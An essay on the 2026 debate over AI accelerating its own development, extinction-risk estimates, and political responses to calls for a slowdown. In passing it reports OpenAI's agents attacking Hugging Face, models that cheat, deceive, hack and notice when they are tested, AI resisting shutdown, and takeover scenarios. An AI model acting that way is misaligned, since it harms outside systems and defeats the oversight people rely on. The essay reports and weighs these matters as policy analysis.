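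DeepMind also measured progress more directly, with an index of how its Gemini models do on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month until April 1, 2026, and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, which is about 30% faster. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could be chance. If it's real, DeepMind is gaining almost two extra months of progress every six months. Amodei thinks the acceleration began in the summer, so including earlier months in the average since April would hide some of it. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

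Other parts of the report are less solid. DeepMind relied on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists. It also found that the share of code changes its agents handled entirely by themselves rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but projections from that rise depend on how one assumes the share will grow. It will pass 50% in the spring of 2030 if it keeps growing by about 0.9 percentage points a month, or around the start of 2028 if it keeps growing by the same proportion each month.

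Google's leaders have been less cautious than its October safety report. That month Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said the company was beginning to get onto the track of recursive self-improvement. In an interview published on November 30, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, attributed faster development and better performance to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He may have been thinking of newer models, since Google released one called Neon in November. But the safety report is better evidence for the period it covers. Mint reported no measurement from him to compare with the index, and an executive promoting a product to a newspaper has less reason to be careful than a team writing a safety report.

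The November findings showed a rough doubling of speed at Anthropic and a small gain at OpenAI. Together with DeepMind's report, they suggest that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, but by very different amounts at different companies. Amodei's "drastically faster" may describe Anthropic accurately, but the public evidence doesn't support it for the whole industry.

### Sacks's argument about failed predictions

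David Sacks had made a technical case against such warnings in August 2025. He wrote on X that people who feared AI had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors far behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He concluded that this prediction had been wrong, because the best models scored similarly on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were developing different specialities. He allowed that this could change.

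This argument deserves more weight than Sacks's later remarks about donors because it rests on comparing a prediction with what happened. Part of it still holds up, since no company has pulled far ahead of the others. Mint reported in November that Google was catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The lack of a runaway winner is evidence only against a take-off by a single company. If every company uses AI to speed up its research, they can all stay close together while the whole industry accelerates. Amodei fears that AI will improve faster than people can make it safe. That could happen in a close race, and might even be more likely in one, because no company wants to slow down first.

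Sacks was also judging a prediction that mostly had no deadline. That is a fault in the prediction, because it couldn't fail by August 2025 or any other date. Some specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since been more specific. In interviews for an October 2026 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, they expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. If nothing like it has happened by the end of 2027, and no government has intervened to prevent it, Sacks can fairly say they were wrong.

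### Slow down by how much?

Ed Zitron, a writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, complained that nobody had defined "slowdown". In September the complaint was fair, because Amodei's three steps refer to "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" without giving a number or unit of measurement.

It is difficult to choose what to limit. Regulators could limit the computing power that companies use to train a model, which is fairly easy to measure, but better methods would let companies get more out of the same computers. Limiting how fast test scores rise would be closer to what people worry about. But DeepMind couldn't tell after several months whether a 30% rise in its own rate of progress was real, and a regulator would have the same trouble enforcing a limit. A compulsory wait is cruder but easier to enforce, and Amodei (2026) later settled on one of 60 to 90 days in *We Must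 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. If they would otherwise reach those levels in 12 months, the far end of his botnet forecast, gaining one year would require slowing development to half speed, and gaining two would require a third. A 75-day wait wouldn't slow it that much. If a company makes a major new model every 180 days and gets nothing else done while it waits, the cycle lengthens to 255 days, which cuts the speed by about 30% and turns 12 months into 17. The critical levels may be further off than the botnet, in which case a mild slowdown would gain more time. But Amodei can't easily claim all at once that the danger is months away, that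 the remedy is mild, and that it will gain a year or two.

Amodei also has to show that companies would use the extra time well. He would have them spend it operating more carefully, aligning models with human values, studying the models' internal workings, and testing them for longer. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying the dangers of AI with them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a far better source of insight into those dangers.

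The comparison is awkward for Amodei because if researchers could learn so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about the models of 2029 from today's. Greenblatt had made a similar objection to Amodei's January essay. Amodei could answer that today's models already cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers can study the behaviour itself. That answer is convincing for misbehaviour that already occurs, but less so for any that depends on abilities no model yet has.

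### What outsiders can check

The Hugging Face attack is the part of Amodei's case with the best public evidence. OpenAI admitted it, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. OpenAI could hardly have made it up, because the victims know what happened on their own systems. But the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

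AI companies hold nearly all the evidence about self-improvement. Outsiders can see how often companies release models and how well these score, which may show that progress has sped up but not why. Argon's scores alone couldn't have told them whether the gains came from AI researchers, more computers or AI itself. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the existing evidence was not enough to measure or forecast how far AI research is being automated. Access to better information depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. CSET also warned that it may be difficult to detect an extreme acceleration in advance, or to rule one out. The lack of public proof is therefore no reason to be confident that AI isn't speeding up its own development.

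Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the botnet forecast is based on. Amodei may have seen unreleased models do things that make 6 to 12 months a sensible estimate, or he may be guessing. Unless he shows evidence for it, others should treat the forecast as an informed person's worry, which is also how he describes it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. The state of the evidence supports Karpf's objection, because if only the companies can see how fast AI is advancing, they also get to decide when it is advancing too fast.

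It also makes embedded evaluators the easiest part of Amodei's plan to justify. Someone who suspects him of exaggerating has as much reason to want independent people inside Anthropic as someone who believes him. Limits on progress require more evidence, including evidence that the acceleration is widespread and that extra time would make AI safer. Evaluators could supply some of that evidence, but only if companies let them publish what they find. Anthropic let METR publish only some of its findings in its November report.

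## Jacob Coxon's resignation and researchers' estimates of extinction

Four days before Amodei called for a slowdown, one of his employees, Jacob Coxon, quit and warned the public in much starker terms. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out.

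Of the nine cases, Coxon's comes closest to what critics of a slowdown describe, because his main argument was the danger of human extinction. He also went further than Amodei. In the thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, he wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more realistic, but that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

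### What Coxon knew and what he gave up

Several of Coxon's colleagues confirmed his claim about what they believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He said the risk from present models was low, but he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

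A few safety researchers can't speak for everyone who builds AI. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that its builders earnestly fear extinction.

Coxon acknowledged that he had no secret evidence of danger, and Gizmodo pointed this out in a mocking article. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. He feared what comes next, and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

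The evidence about Coxon's motive is better than for most people in this debate. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did keep his shares in OpenAI, but a ban on improving models would hardly raise their price. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. He also said that he expected competition to push Anthropic to compromise on safety but hadn't seen it do so, an admission that a disgruntled employee would be unlikely to volunteer.

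### Why this warning spread

The L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views by September 11, and The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* later reported 172 million. Earlier warnings from more senior people had drawn far fewer views. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI over safety in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days.

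Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, made this comparison and offered two explanations. One is that Americans had already turned against data centres that spring, so they were more receptive to bad news about AI. The other is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 172 million views are no reason to believe Coxon over Leike or to dismiss him.

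### What "10%" means

Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave a figure of 70% that week, much higher than Hubinger's. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, a Hindi news report, says Williams gave the number when asked for a percentage. The estimate covers the next three years and applies only if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together. Williams thought regulation and a slowdown were still quite possible. The report's headline gives the 70% without the condition.

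That condition can greatly affect the overall estimate. Suppose Williams saw a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and thought that either would cut the risk to 10% (both numbers are invented). The overall estimate would then be 40%, halfway between 70% and 10%.

The two researchers' estimates also cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year, while 70% over three years would be about 33% a year. Presumably neither thinks the risk is constant, and Hubinger said "above" 10%. But people with similar jobs at rival companies seem to disagree enormously about the risk over the next few years.

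Estimates of extinction can differ this much because there are no past cases to count, as critics of such estimates had already objected. Each estimate is a subjective probability, which is how strongly someone believes that something will happen, not a measured frequency. Comparing a forecaster's predictions with what happened shows how far to trust them, but no one can do this for extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is between 10% and 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

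The estimates also refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's was for AI killing everyone, while Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include a collapse that many people survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists well-known estimates ranging from AI researcher Yann LeCun's figure of below 0.01% to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Such lists mix estimates of different outcomes and include only people who chose to publish a number.

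People outside the industry tend to take these estimates as firmer than researchers mean them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while nobody would board an aircraft whose maker gave it a 10% chance of catastrophe. The comparison is fair about the stakes, since a 10% chance of everyone dying would be intolerable whatever the basis for the number. It is weaker on evidence, because an aircraft engineer could show the test results behind the estimate.

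### Building an estimate from steps

Splitting a gut feeling into steps can make it easier to examine. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, discuss what would have to happen: AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, it takes over the important decisions, its goals conflict with human flourishing, and people die out, either at once or later. A simplified chain for the next ten years might look like this, with invented numbers. Each step's probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

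| Step | Lower guess | Middle guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI far more capable than people | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Its goals conflict seriously with human survival | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| It takes control before anyone can stop it | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Everyone dies as a result | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| **All four** | **1.4%** | **6%** | **17%** |

The last row is the product of the others. In the middle column, 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives 6%. Lowering or raising every step by 15 percentage points changes the total to 1.4% or 17%. These shifts are small enough that nobody could show from present evidence that, for example, 55% is a worse guess than 40% for the second step.

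The way a person sets up the chain also affects the answer. Someone who lists ten things that must all go wrong before humanity dies, and gives each an 80% chance, gets a risk of 11%. Someone who lists five things that must all go right for humanity to survive, each with the same 80% chance, gets a 33% chance of survival and so a risk of 67%. Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists is about which list is right. Each chain also covers only one route to extinction, so the table leaves out others, such as people using AI to build a biological weapon.

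The exercise is useful for showing where two people differ, but it doesn't produce a reliable total. Hubinger's post gave a total without the steps, so a reader who thinks 10% is too high can't tell whether they disagree with him about how soon superintelligence will arrive or about how hard it will be to control.

### What surveys of researchers have found

Surveys are a better guide to the field than the individual estimates that reach the news, because those tend to be striking ones. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the group's 2023 survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part. It randomly gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent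 and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI causing this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. Yet on a broader question, 68% thought AI as capable as humans was more likely to turn out well than badly, and many of the same people took both possibilities seriously.

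The second row gives a reason to doubt these estimates. Extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group of researchers who had carefully worked out the probabilities wouldn't produce this pattern. The wording of the questions seems to have influenced their answers.

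One objection is that people worried about extinction are keener to answer surveys about it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that researchers who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%. This is a strong reply to the charge of bias, but it also means that the 5% figure comes partly from people who had hardly considered the question.

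Grace calls the predictions unreliable. She also discusses another study, in which researchers first told some people about very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace notes that only one study is known to have found this, and doubts that someone who means 0.0001% would write 5% rather than 0% or 1%. She is probably right, but even an effect a thousandth as large would matter.

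The newest expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, between May 19 and June 10, 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress until 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the estimates were 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

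Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is well above typical expert opinion, and Williams's is higher still, even allowing for its condition. The median expert thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was about as likely by the end of the century as Hubinger thought extinction was within ten years, even though the smaller catastrophe should be more likely. The experts answered before the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed some minds. Their figures aren't reassuring either, since few people would accept a 1% chance of losing 800 million lives by 2030.

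The choice of respondents can affect the estimate more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question much like the first AI Impacts one to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the survey answers of 241 models from 33 developers, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers vary far less than human experts' do, but they aren't independent, because developers train their models on much the same text.

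### Why experts disagree

Severin Field traces the disagreement to two views of AI in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers, about 10% of those contacted, and asked how far they agreed with various statements rather than asking for percentages. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and always switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

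Field found that the least worried experts also knew least about AI safety. Only 21% of the sample knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Among those familiar with another safety concept, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the research.

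It could equally be that worried people read more about what worries them. People who know many theological terms are more likely than average to believe in God, but that doesn't show that learning the terms would convert atheists. Field's own experiment gives this reading a little support, since participants barely changed their minds after reading a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology or AI. But five minutes of reading is a weak test, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

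*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and 2026. The models split each argument into premises and labelled them as facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions or values. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the points where the two sides first disagreed.

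Of those points, 40% concerned cause and effect and 26% were forecasts. Facts about the present made up 19%, half what one would expect from how often speakers cited facts. Values made up 11%. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

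This is evidence against the idea that fear of AI is mainly a religion, because values and definitions should then divide the two camps more than they do. But the study covers only guests whom one host chose, and people may leave out their real reasons. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, which helps with assumptions that speakers took for granted but not with motives they hid. The result also gives critics some support. If the disagreement is mostly about forecasts and mechanisms, neither side can fairly claim that the evidence now available settles it.

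### What insiders can know

The Washington Post's editorial denied that AI insiders have special knowledge of future machines and added that they also can't say how society will adapt, The Week reports. The second point is stronger than it may seem. A researcher at an AI company might know more than most people about the first two steps in the table above, but the third depends partly on governments, armies and the security of computer networks, and a specialist in training language models has no particular expertise in those.

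Sceptics can also say that high extinction estimates from safety teams partly reflect who joins them, since people who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to spend a career on it. Marks's remark about senior staff fits this explanation. They may be more worried because they see more, but Anthropic's founders set up the company partly because they were already worried. Selection can also lower the estimates, since some of the most frightened people refuse to work at AI companies, and Coxon left one. A survey of staff on every team, including people who build products, would be more informative than posts from those who chose to write.

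A numerical estimate of extinction risk can do harm if readers mistake it for a measurement. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, recalled hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. One remembered anecdote proves little, but it shows that people who have worked at a lab can still misjudge how fast AI will advance.

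The usual argument for taking insiders' estimates seriously is that they see models the public doesn't. For that reason, Axios' reporters, who had talked to dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, thought it reckless not to take them seriously. The argument is good for forecasts about the near future. An employee who already uses next year's model may well have a better idea of what AI will do next year. Coxon also reported that models routinely notice when researchers are testing them, which is the kind of thing staff see first and others can check later. The argument gets weaker the further a forecast goes beyond the models the companies already have, and Coxon and Hubinger both said that the models they knew were not the danger.

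Grace makes a better reply to the complaint that nobody has a sound basis for these numbers. She argues that a decision to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on its benefits and harms. Governments prepare for pandemics from viruses that don't exist yet and choose sites for nuclear waste that must stay sealed for thousands of years, without past cases to count.

A rough estimate of the risk can be enough for some decisions and useless for others. Growiec and Prettner calculated how much a planner acting for all of humanity should spend to avoid extinction by AI, and found that even a low probability justified large spending on safety research. In some of their scenarios, the planner would rather not build such AI at all. That result depends on how much people would value the enormous wealth that safe AI might bring. If each further increase in wealth adds enough to human welfare,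 the planner may accept the gamble, though reducing the risk is still well worth the money. Whether the risk is 2% or 20% therefore hardly matters when deciding whether to fund more safety research, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to ban all improvement of AI models, as Coxon thought might be necessary. No survey or insider has come close to establishing how large the risk is.

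## President Trump's "hoax" response and the party divide

The Trump administration had dismissed most talk of AI safety long before Coxon resigned. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He added that when a big established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. Trump had already revoked President Biden's order on AI, and he did not sign a full order of his own until June 2026, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

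Vance had argued in Paris that worrying about safety was a poor way to win. In September 2026, Trump claimed instead that the danger was a hoax.

### From no concern to "Hoax Buster"

On September 10, two days after Coxon's post, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, as Business Standard reported. He was worried about losing to China, though he thought the United States was about a year ahead.

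Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12. The next day Trump told CBS News at a golf tournament in Ireland, "We can put guardrails." But he added that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

By September 14 he was much angrier. In a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", comparing it to the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and climate change, and named himself "the Hoax Buster". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) took him to mean that China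 was behind the conspiracy, which goes further than what he wrote.

Hours later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at the All-In Summit, a conference tied to the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu reported. Sacks told CBS News the same day that the alarm was "becoming a panic" and that politicians had an incentive to amplify it in an election season, according to Asianet Newsable. The week before, he and his co-hosts had suggested that it was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation.

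Two of Trump's posts undercut the accusation. In one, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules could bankrupt Anthropic, asking for them would be strong evidence that Amodei is sincere. The question also fits badly with Vance's remark to reporters that morning that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", which implies that the companies expect to gain from regulation.

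In the other post, Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped people like Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In June it had put export controls on Anthropic, which forced the company to withdraw its new model, Fable, days after releasing it. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that officials had come to doubt the model's safeguards. The export controls imply that the administration believes at least some of the dangers are real.

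House Speaker Mike Johnson interpreted "hoax" more narrowly. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him telling reporters that Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". But Coxon and Hubinger had called such a catastrophe possible, not certain. Although it's reasonable to think both were far too gloomy, a hoax requires someone who knows the story is false, and Trump's and Johnson's published remarks don't identify any such person.

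Vance made a more careful argument on the All-In podcast. He asked why AI companies announce that they have "built Frankenstein" and then propose "a one-world governance structure". "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. He added that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest and that, for Amodei, "it's not about regulatory capture", according to The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*. So within about two days of the Trojan horse remark, Vance had dropped the charge of self-interest against the most prominent of these executives. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, a hostile commentary in Salon, Galbraith (2026) called this a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy as they move beyond Trumpism.

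Vance also complained that companies desperate to defend themselves against Anthropic's newest models couldn't get the tools to do it. This is a concrete objection about existing systems. Anthropic had limited access to its best hacking model, and firms left out had reason to feel exposed. But a model that finds security holes for a defender will also find them for an attacker, so wider access wouldn't obviously make anyone safer.

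### Plots, world government and surrender

Conservative outlets developed the theme over the next few days. The Patriot Post's *What's Behind the Sudden AI Shriek-Fest?* (2026) blamed Democrats, who it said feared failing to retake the House on November 3, not an AI apocalypse. The Dossier blamed a network of founders, donors and activists who supposedly want "a U.N. for AI". In The New American, Dragu (2026) asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. The Patriot Post and The Dossier also said a slowdown would mean surrender to China.

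These accusations need different evidence, though people tend to treat them as one. The claim of an election plot is about who started the alarm. The claim about world government is about what the proposals would create. The claim about China is about the consequences of a slowdown, and it could be true even if everyone who wants one is honest.

The world government claim is the weakest. Amodei's embedded evaluators and common standards for companies in democratic countries don't need a global body, though his last step, coordination with authoritarian governments, does need some form of international agreement. The Dossier points out that Altman has long favoured a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency inspects nuclear sites but doesn't govern the countries it inspects. An inspectorate could still grow into something worse, which is close to Peter Thiel's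 fear, and anyone designing one should say how they would prevent that.

The Dossier also calls the plan both a "Paris Climate Deal 2.0 with China" and "unilateral disarmament", but a deal that bound China too wouldn't be unilateral.

Some conservatives disliked Trump's "hoax" response. A writer for PJ Media, who much prefers Trump's light regulation to Sanders's proposals, said it was "not helpful" to call the warnings a manufactured hoax and that the stakes were too high for political games. National Review's editors, quoted in The Week, were "suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation" and thought that slowing down would leave America behind, but they acknowledged that the executives might know of troubling developments they hadn't revealed. Their position is more honest than Trump's because it accepts that the alarm may be justified.

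### Was the alarm an election plot?

The Patriot Post bases its case on timing and shared phrases. It asks why Democrats discovered the danger only just before the midterms. It quotes Kamala Harris, who once called it imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI but now wants to slow frontier development. It also notes that Harris, Barack Obama, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and others were repeating the same warning from industry insiders.

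The order of events doesn't fit a Democratic plot, because the Democratic politicians were each reacting to people in the industry, usually within days. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace development on July 28. Coxon resigned on September 8. At a fundraiser on September 10, Obama urged Democrats to take up the issue, and Hillary Clinton called for an AI commission on September 11. Harris's statement referred to what industry leaders had said "over the weekend", so it came after Amodei's essay.

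The shared phrases have a duller explanation too. These politicians were all repeating Coxon's post, which had gone viral.

If Democrats had invented the scare to win the midterms, they would also have had to involve or persuade people with ties to Trump. Altman has repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, lists a $25 million gift from Greg Brockman, another top OpenAI executive, and his wife Anna among donations to Trump and groups affiliated with him. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, a swing state, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development".

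Messages, payments or meetings that linked the researchers to a campaign would be real evidence, but nobody making the accusation seems to have produced any. Sacks says former Biden officials belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". An investigator could look into that claim, but former officials often work on the subjects they handled in government. A campaign aimed only at the election should also have stopped on November 3, but Amodei published his detailed plan for legislation nearly four weeks later.

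Sacks was right in his milder claim to CBS News that politicians out of power have an incentive to amplify fear before an election, and the warnings gave Democrats a chance to do so. This explains why Democrats repeated the warnings, but not why Coxon or Amodei issued them. Trump also had a strong reason to call the alarm a hoax, whether or not it was one, because AI construction accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term, many voters disliked the data centres, and his party was defending its House majority.

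Critics on the left also argued from motive. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* emphasised that Trump had bought millions of dollars of shares in technology companies.

### What if America slows down and China doesn't?

The argument about China, which Sacks had already made against Sanders's moratorium, deserves the most attention. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump wrote. If he is right, a country that stops alone hands power to its rival. Johnson made the same case more calmly, saying that America would lose its edge under a moratorium, with "serious national security implications for every American family" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

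One reply is that a lead gives a country some room to slow down. Trump put the American lead at about a year. Suppose Chinese companies keep their present speed. The lead would last 12 months if American companies stopped completely. At half speed, they would lose half a month of lead every month, so it would last 24 months. At 70% of their present speed, roughly the effect of a 75-day wait between major models, it would last 40 months.

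These numbers depend on Trump's guess about the US lead, and a president has reason to overstate it. If the lead is really six months, every figure halves. The calculation also assumes that every month of progress is worth the same. If AI increasingly speeds up its own development, the leading country pulls away faster and loses more by slowing down. Still, the choice between a slowdown and losing to China is less stark than Trump and Johnson suggest.

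The Los Angeles Times reports that many people in the industry hold the extreme version of the race argument, in which the first company to master recursive self-improvement can never be caught, so even a short delay could lose the race. But that argument depends on AI soon becoming enormously powerful, which is also what frightens people like Coxon. Someone who believes in that power but thinks people will control it has to explain why control will come easily, and calling the fear a hoax doesn't explain that. The race argument is particularly awkward for Sacks, who argued in 2025 that no company was pulling far ahead. If that's still true, being first by a few months matters much less than Trump supposes.

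The value of winning the AI race also depends on whether a country can control what it builds. An American model that its makers can't control would endanger Americans first. The race argument is therefore strongest for people who think the risk of losing control is low, and the two sides disagree about the evidence on that risk.

Asked whether China would slow down too, Sacks told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to The Patriot Post. Verification is a real problem, because a government could secretly train a model in a data centre that foreign inspectors never see, and Amodei's plan depends on solving it. Johnson rejected any transnational agency for AI, but he evidently thought some promises between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping were worth having. He expected the two to discuss the subject and said they needed to "make commitments to one another".

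The signals from Beijing were mixed. Trump wrote on September 14 that Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, but Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, noted that Trump didn't say where Xi had announced this. On the same day, China's spy chief warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's control of the country. That fear would give the government its own reason to restrict AI, though it might only tighten censorship. China's foreign ministry responded to the American debate by criticising "fearmongering" and "vicious competition".

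The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China, according to The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*. In the same month, American conservatives described a slowdown as surrender to China. Each could point to part of Amodei's position, because he wanted to slow American companies and also to restrict China's supply of advanced chips. The Chinese reaction counts against the idea that his slowdown plan favours Beijing, but it also supports sceptics who doubt that Beijing would ever agree to it.

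### Republicans who wanted rules

The split in Congress didn't follow party lines neatly. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a "kill switch". The company, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy said that recursive self-improvement could, at worst, put a model beyond human control, a view much closer to Coxon's fear than to Trump's posts.

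On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the AI kill switch bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay. Paul's objection is fair if the bill defines "advanced" loosely, but a tighter definition would resolve it. A kill switch wouldn't slow AI development, so a senator could vote for one and still want to beat China in AI.

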